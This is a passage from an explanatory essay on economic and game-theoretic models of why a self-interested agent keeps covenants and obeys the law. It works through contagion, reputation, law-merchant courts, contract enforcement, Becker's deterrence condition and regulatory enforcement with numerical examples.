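Contagion faces a further difficulty in a market of buyers and sellers. In the crate game, a trader who expects to meet an honest partner still gains something immediately by breaching, but a buyer gains nothing by refusing to buy from an honest seller. Pei considers a buyer cheated by a seller in the first round. The buyer believes that only that seller has become dishonest and that the next one is probably honest, so she buys as before and does not spread the contagion.

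Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz found an equilibrium that avoids this by delaying the punishment. During a long opening phase, cheated buyers carry on as if nothing had happened. When the phase ends, each of them can believe that the cheating began long ago and has already reached many other people, so refusing to buy makes sense. Such a market can therefore sustain honest trade without records, but this equilibrium requires a lot of coordination among buyers. A seller who doubted that they could manage it would have little fear of being punished for cheating.

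Some laws protect the public rather than a trading partner. If people can observe only the level of pollution in a shared river, one firm's waste hardly changes what they see. Wolitzky reports that he and Takuo Sugaya proved that when rewards and punishments can only be collective, the patience needed to deter a firm from dumping grows almost exponentially with the number of firms. He calls this condition extremely restrictive. Monitoring each firm separately makes the problem much easier. The prospect of lost cooperation is therefore a much better reason not to cheat a customer than not to pollute a river that hundreds of others also pollute.

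### Mistakes, forgiveness and false accusations

Even honest people sometimes fail to comply, whether by mistake or through bad luck, as when a merchant loses a ship. If a single failure makes someone an outcast forever, everyone will eventually be an outcast. The economist Robert Sugden studied a more forgiving strategy, which Vanderschraaf suggests could repair Hobbes's argument. An offender regains good standing by complying for a set number of rounds while the others breach against him, after which they comply with him again. Sugden proved that this strategy can be an equilibrium among patient players and that it survives occasional mistakes.

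Quick forgiveness can fail to deter breaches that are hard to trace. In the crate game, one round of penance gives the offender 0 instead of 3. If the others trace every breach, this deters him when δ is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for the grim trigger. If they trace only one breach in ten, his expected loss is at most 0.3 against a gain of 2, so one round cannot deter even the most patient offender. The penance would have to last at least seven rounds. A group that traces most breaches can forgive quickly, but one that traces few has to punish the offenders it catches harshly, including some who made honest mistakes.

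Contagion needs some forgiveness for the same reason. Ellison's version tolerates small amounts of noise because the next amnesty ends any contagion started by a mistake. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement* uses a related strategy in which traders punish a failure only some of the time. Their welfare falls as mistakes become more common and as breach becomes more profitable. Wolitzky cautions that a mistake rate that is harmless in a small group may be harmful in a large one. If each of 1,000 traders makes a mistake once in 1,000 rounds, there will be about one mistake every round, and a contagion will nearly always be under way.

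People who always breach do more damage than people who occasionally slip, because they keep breaching after an amnesty. Wolitzky and Sugaya modeled an anonymous market in which each person has a fixed chance, however small, of always breaching. They proved that if the market is large enough, average payoffs are close to those of universal breach, no matter how patient everyone else is. Suppose that about 100 of 10,000 traders always breach. Nobody can tell whether the true number is 100 or 101, so any selfish trader can breach too with almost no effect on how others behave.

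Recognizing partners helps cooperation if each pair meets often, because each pair can then run its own grim trigger. If particular partners seldom meet again, Wolitzky and Sugaya's negative result still holds, because nobody can watch enough people to know whom to punish. Cooperation can survive in their model if partners tell each other, before they deal, what they think of everyone else, because information about the whole group then spreads fast enough for people to punish the offender.

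Gossip about who breaks the rules can be false. Vanderschraaf describes a computer model by Gaylord and D'Andria in which agents who meet exchange blacklists of known offenders. The blacklists are always truthful, and over time the agents who comply with the innocent and shun the guilty do better than those who cheat. When Vanderschraaf let cheats add their innocent victims to the lists, the cheats did better than the honest agents, who had begun to punish the wrong people. If liars can spoil a clean record, it protects an agent less, and the agent has less reason to keep it. Vanderschraaf therefore thinks such strategies depend on institutions, such as credit bureaus, that make records reliable.

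### When the last round is known

The threshold for compliance also assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose the two traders know that they will trade for exactly ten seasons. In the tenth there is no future business to lose, so both breach. They can foresee that nothing they do in the ninth season will affect the tenth, so they breach in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning leads them to breach in every earlier season. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it applies to any known number of seasons, however large.

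Kavka and Skyrms used the argument against Hobbes. Nobody lives long enough to make a million covenants. If this limit is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, cooperation unravels from the millionth covenant back to the first. But common knowledge is a very strong assumption. Ordinary traders know that they will die, but not who will be dealing with whom at the end, or how carefully the others have thought about it. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

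Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the number of rounds known and instead introduced a slight doubt about one of the players. Suppose trader A is selfish and rational, but trader B thinks there is a 1 percent chance that A can only play tit-for-tat, complying in the first round and then copying B's previous move. If A ever breaches without provocation, B learns that A is selfish and rational, backward induction applies, and both breach until the end, so A loses the benefits of cooperation in the remaining rounds.

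B also has a reason to comply. He can comply until A first breaches, then breach in every round after that. If A does play tit-for-tat, B gets the full benefit of cooperation in every remaining round, and if A does not, B has at most one bad round. With enough rounds to go, even a 1 percent chance of the benefit outweighs the loss. A can foresee this, so A imitates tit-for-tat until the game is nearly over.

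Kreps and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone breaches. The limit depends on the payoffs and on B's doubt, but not on the length of the relationship. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, their proof guarantees that A will imitate tit-for-tat while more than about 600 rounds remain if B's doubt is 1 percent, or more than about 60 if it is 10 percent. They say that their limits are loose, so cooperation may last much longer. But the proof does not guarantee cooperation in a relationship of fifty rounds at either level of doubt.

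Even if B knows that A is selfish, A will keep imitating tit-for-tat if he is not sure that B knows. A hopes to deceive B, and B will pretend to be deceived because he profits too. The argument also works with further layers of uncertainty about who knows what, as long as A's selfishness does not become common knowledge.

It matters what the players doubt. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who suspect that the other might prefer mutual compliance to cheating a complier. Cooperation then requires both players to have this suspicion, since otherwise they breach throughout. Even when both have it, cooperation until near the end is only one possible equilibrium, and each player must expect the other to cooperate too. A selfish agent that hopes to profit from others' doubts about it therefore does best if they think it may be a strict reciprocator, someone who answers every breach with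 a breach.

The reply explains how selfish agents could cooperate for most of a long relationship, even when they can foresee its end. It does not apply to the last round, so the merchant on her final voyage still keeps the money.

### Why reputations wear out

A player in the crate game knows whether his partner's crate was full, but buyers often can't tell whether a merchant is at fault. Grain may arrive spoiled because the merchant bought bad grain or because sea water got into the hold. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson 2003) studies a long-lived player who deals with a succession of partners. Each partner deals only once and sees a public record of unreliable signals about past dealings. The partners think that the long-lived player may be committed to a fixed way of behaving. If she is selfish, and behaving that way is not in her interest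 in a single dealing, they will almost certainly learn in the long run that she is not committed to it.

Their example can be read as a story about a seller, who gets 2 from a trusting buyer if she is honest and 3 if she cheats. If she cheats a wary buyer, she gets 1. Suppose that bad reports follow one in ten honest sales and three in ten dishonest ones, and that buyers expect a selfish seller to cheat. After one bad report, a buyer who was 60 percent sure that the seller is committed to honesty becomes only about 33 percent sure, while a buyer who was 99 percent sure is still about 97 percent sure. A seller with a better reputation therefore loses less by cheating once.

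The selfish seller therefore cheats from time to time, and her bad reports build up faster than an honest seller's would. She can't avoid this by always being honest. If buyers expected selfish and committed sellers to behave alike, they would learn nothing from a bad report and ignore it, so she would have no reason to be honest. But when buyers can see exactly what she does, a single breach exposes her, and she can keep her reputation forever by never cheating.

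Reputation is still worth a great deal to her. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had shown that a sufficiently patient seller in this position averages nearly 2 a round, counting from the start. If buyers knew from the beginning that she was selfish, she could average at most 1.5 with reports this unreliable, because buyers would have to punish her for bad reports to keep her honest, and those reports would sometimes be due to bad luck.

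The reason to comply is therefore strongest while buyers are unsure whether she is honest. It weakens once they are nearly certain that she is, and disappears once they know that she is not. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing the uncertainty. They point to models in which the long-lived player's type can change by chance, as it might when a firm changes hands. Buyers then never become certain, so a bad report continues to matter.

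### Breaches that nobody can trace

Vanderschraaf's "Invisible Foole" is Hobbes's Foole with the ring of Gyges, which makes him invisible. The ring also lets him look like someone else, so he can make a covenant under another person's appearance, take what he is owed and vanish. His neighbors then punish the person he impersonated. Vanderschraaf asks whether the threat of losing other people's cooperation could still deter him from breaking covenants.

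One possibility is that the ring stops working. Vanderschraaf supposes that people forgive ordinary offenders who serve their penance but never again keep a covenant with anyone they discover has used a ring. They have some reason to be this severe, because ring users are dangerous to deal with and cause innocent people to be punished. If the chance of exposure in each period is high enough and the players are patient enough, the Foole does better to keep his covenants.

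This threat deters an occasional cheat better than a habitual one. In the crate game with δ at 0.95, suppose that anyone who has ever used a ring has a 2 percent chance of exposure each round. Using it once gains the Foole 2, but his expected loss from eventual exposure is about 11. Using it every round until exposure gains him about 29 in expectation, and the expected loss is still about 11 because his neighbors can exclude him only once. The threat would deter habitual cheating only if each breach added to the risk of exposure or the punishment grew with the number of breaches.

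If instead the ring never fails, the neighbors cannot punish the Foole because they never learn who he is, but they may stop trusting anyone. Vanderschraaf imagines that each person who suffers an unprovoked breach has some chance of permanently refusing to perform for anybody. Their partners may then do the same, so distrust spreads much as it does in Kandori's contagion. The Foole profits from covenants that other people keep, so he loses his income when they stop. If he values future income enough, he does better not to use the ring.

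This argument can work when q is zero because it drops the assumption that untraced breaches change nobody's behavior. It has the same weaknesses as other forms of contagion. In a large society where some people break covenants anyway, one more thief makes almost no difference to how much people trust each other, as Hume's sensible knave saw. The threat of a general collapse is most plausible in a small community that has seen few breaches, or against an agent that commits enough breaches to change how people behave.

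Vanderschraaf himself considers both replies inconclusive. The Invisible Foole has no prior reason to expect that the people he meets will ever become so punitive. Some historical stories describe powerful states and rulers who suffered terribly once they lost power, and Vanderschraaf cites the Melians' warning to Athens in Thucydides, but he calls such examples thin anecdotal evidence that people would adopt these strategies. He claims only that even an agent with perfect concealment can have a self-interested reason to keep its covenants, and that whether it has one depends on how the people around it respond to being cheated.

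## Models of trade, exclusion and alliance

The people around someone who might cheat have their own interests. A buyer must decide whether to pay in advance, and a friend must decide whether to stand by someone who has cheated. Several models predict what selfish people would do in these positions.

### Why a selfish merchant wants to be sued

In the one-sided dilemma, the merchant loses her profit of 30, because a buyer who can neither sue her nor deal with her again will not pay 100 in advance. Lowering her price does not solve the problem. If the buyer, who values the grain at 120, thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she will deliver, he will pay at most 60. An honest merchant would refuse, because the cargo costs her 70. Only a merchant who means to cheat would accept 60, and the buyer knows this, so he pays nothing.

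If buyers were more trusting, a cheat would prefer not to be bound by a contract. If they thought 60 percent of merchants deliver, they would pay up to 72. At that price, an honest merchant would earn 2 and a cheat would keep all 72, well above the 30 she could earn under an enforceable contract. But if honest merchants can choose to be bound, they will, because they would earn 30 instead of 2. Anyone who still asks for payment without a contract then reveals that she is a cheat, so the cheat has to accept a contract too.

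D'Agostino and Lisciandra (2014), in *Binding and Non-Binding Contracts*, develop this reasoning for a client who pays a worker only after the work is done. The worker cannot tell honest clients from selfish ones, and selfish clients always imitate honest ones. If 80 percent of clients are honest, a client without a binding contract must promise the worker 1.25 for every 1 that the work costs him. A binding contract removes this premium, so an honest client prefers one if setting it up costs less than 25 percent of the price. In their simulations, a legal system helps most where the worker's effort is very valuable, as with high-quality goods or punctual delivery. It does little for standardized goods, and for some parameter values it does harm.

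Lenders face the same problem. A lender who expects one in five borrowers to default and repay nothing must charge 25 percent interest to break even. That interest adds to the debt, so borrowers gain more by defaulting. A lender who can sue can charge less. Long contracts need even more protection, because a supplier who builds a warehouse for one customer may have no other use for it if the customer backs out.

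Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, describes contract law as voluntary coercion, in which the buyer accepts an obligation in order to impose one on the seller. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of its penalties. Rasmusen argues that without courts this man cannot find partners, though a good man can. A self-interested person may therefore have more to gain from courts than an honest one.

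### Honesty needs a profit margin

Some promises, such as one about the quality of grain, are hard for a court to check. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the prospect of repeat sales alone would make a selfish firm keep such a promise. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. A firm may cheat even though every buyer hears of a breach by the next season and never again pays that firm for high quality.

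Suppose good grain costs the merchant 70 a cargo, and mouldy grain that looks sound on the quay costs 40. If competition drives the price of good grain down to 70, she earns nothing by selling it and has no future profit to lose. She can make 30 once by shipping mouldy grain at the same price. Buyers can foresee this, so they refuse to pay more than the price of mouldy grain.

The price of good grain therefore has to exceed its cost. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a profit of 3 a season forever is worth 30 today, which is what the merchant saves by cheating once. Buyers can trust her only if the price is at least 73. In this example, the margin must be at least the interest rate times the saving from cheating. This is the compliance threshold for repeated dealings, with the price now determining v, the value of continued dealings. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money"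 that consumers pay to get what they were promised.

The margin has to be larger if the merchant can sell more by cheating. If she can ship two mouldy cargoes in place of one good one, the price must be about 77, and if she can ship eleven, no price is high enough. The margin also has to be larger if buyers don't learn of every breach. If they trace only half, she needs a margin of 6 on a single cargo.

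Legal penalties have the opposite effect. If cheating carried an expected fine of 20, she would gain only 10 from it, and a margin of 1 would be enough to keep her honest. She could then sell at 71 and take customers from merchants nobody can sue.

A steady profit of 3 a season attracts other merchants. They cannot undercut her, because buyers assume that any grain priced below 73 is mouldy. Instead, they spend money on things they cannot resell, such as a sign with the firm's name or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Once each has spent 30 this way, 3 a season is only a normal return, and nobody else wants to enter. The sign serves as collateral, since it becomes worthless if the firm cheats. Buyers who do not know a firm's costs can also infer from conspicuous spending that the firm has a lot to lose, which Klein and Leffler see as one function of advertising.

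Like other arguments from repeated dealing, this one fails if buyers know which season will be the firm's last, or if they would rather have cheap mouldy grain than pay the premium. MacLeod compares legal enforcement with enforcement through reputation and finds that the efficiency of this mechanism depends heavily on the characteristics of the good. In a competitive trade with thin margins and few sunk investments, a selfish firm may have little reason to keep its promises except fear of being taken to court.

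### A judge without police

Klein and Leffler assume that everyone hears about a breach. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) consider traders who never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about a new partner's past. Without some institution to inform them, these traders always cheat. The model therefore adds a judge who keeps records but has no power to enforce his decisions. It draws on the law merchant, a body of commercial rules that medieval merchants are said to have applied in their own courts.

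In each round, two strangers meet and go through the following steps:

1. Each may pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, and each either keeps the bargain or cheats.
3. A trader whose partner cheated may complain to the judge at some cost, but only if he paid the fee in step 1.
4. The judge establishes the facts and awards damages if the complaint is valid.
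5. The cheat either pays the damages or refuses.
6. The judge permanently records any unpaid judgment.

Traders keep the bargain only if both have paid the fee and neither has an unpaid judgment. In one of the paper's examples, an honest trade earns each party 1, while cheating an honest partner earns 7. The fee is 1/3, a complaint costs 3, and a cheat who pays a judgment gives up 2 for every 1 his victim receives. The discount factor, δ, is 0.9.

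A cheat who pays damages of 3 loses 6. If he refuses to pay, he loses all future trade, which is worth 2/3 a round after the fee and therefore 6 in total, so he is just willing to pay. His victim is just willing to complain, because the complaint costs 3 and brings 3 in damages. Cheating earns 7 but costs 6 in damages, which leaves 1, the same as honest trade. A trader pays the fee because he cannot complain without it, and a partner who knows this will cheat him.

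A trader who checks his partner's record helps deter cheating against everyone, but selfish people would usually leave this work to others. The judge solves the problem by giving the right to complain, which each trader wants for himself, only to those who make the check.

The judge must not award too much. Damages of 4 would cost the cheat 8, more than his future trade is worth, so he would refuse to pay. His victim would expect this and would not spend 3 on a complaint, so the judge would have nothing to record. A court without police can therefore take no more from a merchant than her future trade is worth to her, which is nothing on her last voyage.

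When the system works, nobody cheats, and the fee is its only running cost. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that state courts had the advantage of avoiding this cost, because a state that can seize property does not need every trader to keep checking records.

Historians dispute whether medieval trade worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs that inspired the model. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs locked up merchants caught cheating there. The model shows that records can make judgments effective without force, but it does not show that any fair relied on records alone.

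The judge may also be corrupt and demand a bribe from an honest trader, threatening to report a false unpaid judgment if the trader refuses. In the equilibrium that Milgrom and colleagues describe, a trader who pays once expects the same demand in every later round, which would leave him no profit from future trade. If he refuses and stays away for one round, he expects no further demands. The judge would then lose his fee and gain nothing from the threat, so he does not make it.

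Traders must be slightly more patient for this protection to work than for the rest of the system. In the example, a trader who pays a bribe can cheat in that round and ignore the judgment, which earns him 6 2/3 minus the bribe. Refusing earns him 6, so he would pay a small bribe. The discount factor has to rise from 0.9 to about 0.91 before he refuses every bribe.

Milgrom and colleagues think bribes are hardest to prevent when they come from traders who want to hide a real unpaid judgment. Such a trader could also earn 6 2/3 by cheating one more victim and share the gain with the judge. If judges sell clean records in this way, a cheat has less reason to pay what he owes.

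### Competing to be chosen

In the law-merchant model, people refuse to deal with a cheat in order to punish him. They may also avoid him because they have found someone better. In partner choice, people select partners from several candidates, who compete to be chosen. Suppose three merchants each offer the buyer a cargo for 100, and he puts their chances of delivering at 95, 90 and 80 percent. He expects to gain 14 from the first and 8 from the second, and to lose 4 with the third, so he buys from the first. The second may never have cheated anyone, and he would buy from her if she were the only merchant in port. To win his order, she has to cut her price to 94. The third has to cut hers to 82, which costs her 18 of the 30 she hoped to earn.

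A buyer with only one possible supplier can punish her only by giving up trade he wants. If he has three merchants to choose from, he loses little by leaving one, so his threat to leave is easy to believe. He also judges each merchant against her rivals, so one who has always kept her promises may still lose business to someone who seems more reliable. This gives her a reason to build a better record than she would need with a fixed partner.

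But a cheat can look for new partners too. *Non-Legal Sanctions* (Panther 1998) describes models by Rachel Kranton and by Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray in which people can leave a partner at any time and are then matched with another. New partners cooperate only a little at first and build up slowly, so a cheat who leaves has to start again. Suppose honest partners earn 1 each in their first season together, 2 in their second and 3 in every later season. A cheat who leaves an established partner earns 2 less in the next season and 1 less in the one after. At δ = 0.9, this loss is worth about 2.6 today, enough to deter a gain of 2 but not a gain of 3. In another of Kranton's models, cheats have to trade in an anonymous market. The more people trade there, the easier it is to find a partner and the less a cheat loses.

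Partner choice gives an agent a reason to seem reliable, but people may disagree about what makes someone unreliable. In *Norms, Rationality, and Communication*, Engert asks what C should conclude about A if A has cheated B, since C may have different business with A or belong to a different group. "Do we expect murder from a shoplifter?" he asks. He argues that rationality alone cannot settle such questions, and that people settle them by following shared norms, which let each person predict how the others will respond.

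### Taking sides in a dispute

When bystanders to a dispute take different sides, they may end up fighting each other. The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban based a theory of moral judgment on this problem. If bystanders always back the stronger party, they all take the same side and the fight is short, but the strongest person can exploit everyone else. If they back their friends, no single person dominates, but the two sides may be evenly matched and the fight may be long and costly. DeScioli and Kurzban argue that moral judgment gives bystanders another option, which is to oppose whoever has broken a publicly known rule. This lets bystanders take the same side without always supporting the same person.

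Suppose ten people hear the buyer accuse the merchant of cheating, and each takes a side and loses 1 for every bystander on the other side. One of the ten is the merchant's friend, and she will do him favors worth 5 if he supports her. If the other nine back the buyer, he would lose 9 by supporting her, which is more than the favors are worth, so he sides with the buyer. If three of the nine back her, he loses 6 by supporting her and 3 by siding with the buyer, so he supports her because the favors outweigh the extra loss of 3.

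A merchant who breaks a widely known rule may therefore lose even her friends, even if none of them cares about the buyer or the rule. A pointless or cruel rule can bring bystanders onto the same side just as effectively as a useful one, provided that everyone knows it and can tell who broke it. DeScioli and Kurzban were writing about morality, but their reasoning extends to law because governments publish laws and courts announce who has broken them.

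### Law as a public standard

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) model a legal order with no central enforcer, in which the only deterrent is collective punishment by individuals. A seller deals with two buyers and may wrong either of them. Losing one buyer would not deter the seller, but losing both would. Suppose each buyer's future business is worth 40 to the seller, and she gains 70 by cheating one of them. If only the victim leaves, she is 30 better off, but if both leave, she is 10 worse off.

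The threat works only if the second buyer is willing to give up profitable trade because of a wrong done to someone else. He has a reason to do this only if it helps ensure that the first buyer will do the same for him. The buyers may also disagree about what counts as a wrong. One may regard every late delivery as a breach, while the other excuses delays caused by bad weather. If each acts on his own view, they may never stop trading with the seller at the same time.

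A public institution that classifies the merchant's conduct as wrongful or acceptable can solve this problem. A buyer does not have to agree with every ruling, as long as the rulings protect him often enough to be worth the boycotts he has to join. Hadfield and Weingast argue that legal systems tend to have general, stable rules and open proceedings because buyers cannot coordinate a boycott around rulings they cannot predict or observe.

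The legal scholar Richard McAdams also stresses coordination in *The Expressive Powers of Law*, one of the two books that Rasmusen reviews. Drivers want to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, whichever side that is. A law requiring them to drive on the right creates a focal point, a solution that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Rasmusen points out that expectations matter more here than fines, since a driver who expected everyone else to keep left would rather get a ticket than cause an accident. McAdams also considers disputes in which each party wants the other to give way but fighting would be the worst outcome for both. A public rule about who has the right of way can help settle such a dispute even without a penalty.

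These models suggest why a selfish agent should obey the law instead of merely pleasing its partners. A merchant with three customers can learn what each one objects to, but she cannot learn this about a lender she will need in ten years or the bystanders to a future dispute. The law is a standard that all of these people can consult, and strangers can understand a judgment against her without investigating the facts. She therefore has more reason to obey the law if she depends on many different people, and less if she depends on one powerful partner who does not care about the law or if nobody will learn of the breach.

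Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, objects that self-interest does not explain why anyone punishes rule-breakers. For example, if legislators do their jobs because voters would otherwise remove them from office, Anderson asks why purely self-interested voters would bother to vote. The law-merchant model partly answers this, because its traders gain by checking records and making complaints. But the model starts with a judge already in place, and setting up a court takes work that selfish people might leave to others.

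The objection is serious for anyone who wants to explain a whole society by self-interest. It matters less to the merchant, who loses the same trade whether her customers shun her out of indignation or calculation. Her reason to comply can therefore be entirely selfish even if their reasons for shunning her are not.

### When allies and the law disagree

An agent's allies may have stricter rules than the law. Contract law ordinarily allows a party to break a contract and pay damages. Rasmusen cites research on New York diamond dealers, whose norm is never to break a contract. A dealer who broke one and paid damages would have met her legal obligations but might still lose her trade. She does best to follow the stricter rule, which satisfies both the law and her partners. Rasmusen adds that people sometimes welcome the law's leniency because keeping a promise has become very expensive. But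 a self-interested agent benefits from it only if its partners are equally lenient.

The conflict is harder when allies demand something illegal. Suppose a ring of merchants smuggles grain past customs and refuses to deal with anyone who pays the duty. Being in the ring is worth 60 to a merchant, including the duty she saves. If she is caught, she loses 100 in court and 270 in trade with everyone else. Smuggling is then in her interest if the probability of being caught is below 60/370, or about 16 percent.

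Membership may be worth less than it seems. Courts do not enforce agreements to smuggle, so members of the ring cannot rely on contracts with each other. They have to rely on trust, future profits or what Panther calls extra-legal sanctions, which are illegal punishments common in organized crime. Each member also knows enough to expose the others, which raises q.

In the coordination models, people have reason to follow whatever standard others actually use, which may not be the law. Suppose every merchant in the port smuggles, everyone knows it and nobody shuns smugglers. The merchant then risks only the 100 in court, not the 270 in trade, so smuggling pays unless q is above 60 percent.

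## Models of enforcement and prosecution

If customs officers catch the merchant not paying duty on her grain, they can seize her ship, though her customers and allies may not care whether she paid. The officers can do this even on her last voyage, when she has no future trade to lose. A self-interested agent therefore has to predict what both officials and trading partners will do.

### The bad man's calculation

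Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), advised anyone who wants to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he asks what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes also held that a legal duty is only a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for doing or omitting something. This definition has much the same problem as Austin's, but the bad man's question is a good one whether or not Holmes was right about what law is. Holmes wanted lawyers to separate law from morality so that they could see the law clearly. He was not recommending cynicism, and he thought the practice of law tends to make people better.

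The economist Gary Becker (1974) put the bad man's question in mathematical terms in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. He assumed that a person commits an offense if he expects to benefit more from it than from the best other use of his time. If he is indifferent to risk, he expects to lose from the offense when qF, the chance of discovery times the legal penalty, exceeds the gain g. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 1,000, a 10 percent chance of discovery reduces his expected profit to zero.

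Discovery also costs an offender future trade. Using the value of lost dealings from the repeated-game models, compliance pays when

g ≤ q[F + δv/(1 − δ)].

If the offender loses 10 a season in trade and δ is 0.95, the lost trade is worth 190 today. The total loss on discovery is then 1,190, and the chance of discovery needed to deter him falls from 10 percent to about 8.4 percent. Lost trade makes little difference here because the penalty is already large. It matters more when the penalty is small:

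| Legal penalty (F) | Chance of discovery needed, penalty alone | Chance needed, with 190 of lost trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 8.4% |
| 200 | 50% | 26% |
| 0 | out of reach | 53% |

The relevant penalty is the one the court can collect. A merchant who owns only 200 cannot pay a fine of 1,000, so she belongs in the second row unless the court can also imprison her. Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on his freedom.

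Doubling the penalty and doubling the chance of discovery have the same effect on qF, but offenders may not respond to them equally. Someone who dislikes risk will fear a 5 percent chance of losing 2,000 more than a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000, while someone who enjoys risk will fear it less. Becker cites early studies of seven felonies across American states, in which higher chances of conviction and heavier punishments were both associated with fewer offenses. The chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, which in his model means that offenders enjoy risk. Impatience could also explain this difference, since impatient offenders would care little about extra years at the end of a long sentence. Part of the correlation between convictions and offenses could also arise because a crime wave can overload the police and so lower the chance of conviction.

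### When paying damages costs less than performing

Holmes thought that a contract only obliges someone to either do what he promised or pay damages. He cited the English judge Edward Coke, who objected to forcing a man to grant a lease he had promised, because the man had meant to keep the choice of paying damages instead.

Economists later called it "efficient breach" when using this choice leaves nobody worse off. Suppose the merchant has bought the grain and is about to deliver it when a second buyer offers her 180. The first buyer paid 100 for grain worth 120 to him, so full damages are 120. If she sells to the second buyer and pays the damages, she is 60 better off than if she had delivered. The first buyer has 120 in money instead of grain worth 120 to him, and the grain goes to someone who values it more. The merchant therefore has a self-interested reason to breach, and the law may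 tolerate it. Holmes noted an exception for the relatively few cases in which a court orders performance and imprisons anyone who refuses.

The argument assumes that the victim always recovers his full loss. If he recovers it only half the time, the merchant's expected damages are 60, and she gains by selling to anyone who offers more than that. Such a breach is wasteful if the new buyer values the grain at less than the 120 it is worth to the first buyer. If her other customers are as strict about contracts as the New York diamond dealers, even an efficient breach loses her trade worth 270 at the figures used earlier, far more than the 60 she gains from the breach.

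Criminal punishments are harder to treat as prices, because courts tend to punish repeat offenses more severely, whereas a price normally stays the same from one purchase to the next.

### An enforcer with a memory

Becker's condition treats each breach as a separate decision, but inspectors keep records on firms. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington showed how much difference these records can make. He wanted to explain why most American firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though inspections were infrequent and fines were rare. In his model, the regulator keeps two lists. Firms on the trusted list get few inspections. A firm found in violation moves to a watched list, where inspections are more frequent and fines heavier, and it can return only after an inspector finds it in compliance.

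In a customs example, the duty costs a merchant 20 a voyage, and the law caps the fine for evading it at 50. Inspectors search 10 percent of trusted ships and 30 percent of watched ones. A trusted merchant caught evading pays no fine but goes on the watched list. A watched merchant caught evading pays the fine, but she returns to the trusted list if inspectors search her ship and find that she has paid the duty.

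Even on the watched list, a selfish merchant who evades the duty faces an expected fine of only 15 a voyage, which is less than the duty. But with a discount factor of δ = 0.95, she does best to pay the duty whenever she is on that list, because paying is her only way back to the other list, where evasion costs her almost nothing. She pays the duty on about a quarter of her voyages and never pays a fine. If all merchants behave this way, inspectors search about 15 percent of ships. If inspectors searched the same number at random, the expected fine would be 7.5, and no selfish merchant would ever pay the duty.

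She still evades on three voyages out of four. She will comply while she is trusted only if being watched hurts her in other ways, such as long delays in port, which with these numbers would have to cost her more than 70 a voyage. Hostile attention from enforcers can therefore be a reason to obey, but in this example it has to cost her a lot before it deters a first offense.

The political scientist John Scholz (1984) treated regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a firm and an agency. The agency can enforce every technicality or overlook trivial violations by firms that are trying to comply. The firm can comply in good faith or evade whatever it can. Each is tempted to exploit the other, and both do badly when the agency is strict and the firm is determined to evade. Scholz recommended that the agency play tit-for-tat, starting out lenient, becoming strict when the firm evades,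 and becoming lenient again when the firm returns to compliance.

If strict enforcement costs the firm an extra 50 a year in paperwork and disputes, and evading once saves it 30, the threat of one strict year deters a firm with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 that expects the agency to notice at least two times in three. The threat works only if the agency is otherwise lenient, because a firm that always faces strict enforcement pays the 50 whether or not it evades.

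In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's responses in a pyramid. The regulator begins with persuasion and, if the firm does not comply, moves up through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking its licence. Most cases should end near the bottom because firms know that harsher penalties will follow if they do not comply. This is cheaper than prosecuting everyone, and it lets the regulator treat an honest mistake differently from defiance. But the regulator has to deal with the same firm repeatedly, and the firm has to believe that the regulator would revoke its licence, which is harder to believe if the firm runs a town's only hospital.

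### What a prosecution costs

Prosecutors choose whom to charge and with what, so a company cannot determine its penalty from the statute alone. On October 1, 2026, Colin McDonald, head of the US Department of Justice's new National Fraud Enforcement Division, told his prosecutors to weigh ten factors heavily against a company when deciding whether to charge it. Sher Tremonte's *DOJ's National Fraud Enforcement Division Outlines New Investigation And Enforcement Priorities* (2026) lists the factors, which include management involvement, schemes lasting three years or more, losses of at least $25 million and efforts to conceal the fraud from government agencies or auditors.

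The concealment factor bears directly on the self-interested argument, because wrongdoers hide what they have done to lower q, the chance of discovery. Suppose hiding a fraud cuts that chance from 10 to 5 percent but raises the penalty from 1,000 to 3,000. The expected penalty then rises from 100 to 150, so the fraudster would have done better not to hide it.

An investigation is expensive even if it ends without charges. According to Steptoe's *Recalibrating The Disclosure Decision*, internal investigations regularly cost companies millions of dollars. Becker noted that his model could include the cost of arrests and trials that do not lead to conviction, but he did not work this out. These costs deter less than their size suggests, because innocent people bear them too. Suppose an investigation costs 200, and a complying merchant has a 2 percent chance of facing one while a cheat has a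 12 percent chance. Cheating then raises her expected investigation cost from 4 to 24. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 1,000 and 190 of lost trade, this increase lowers the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating from 8.4 percent to about 6.7 percent. The cost of investigations would not deter cheating if prosecutors investigated honest and dishonest merchants equally often.

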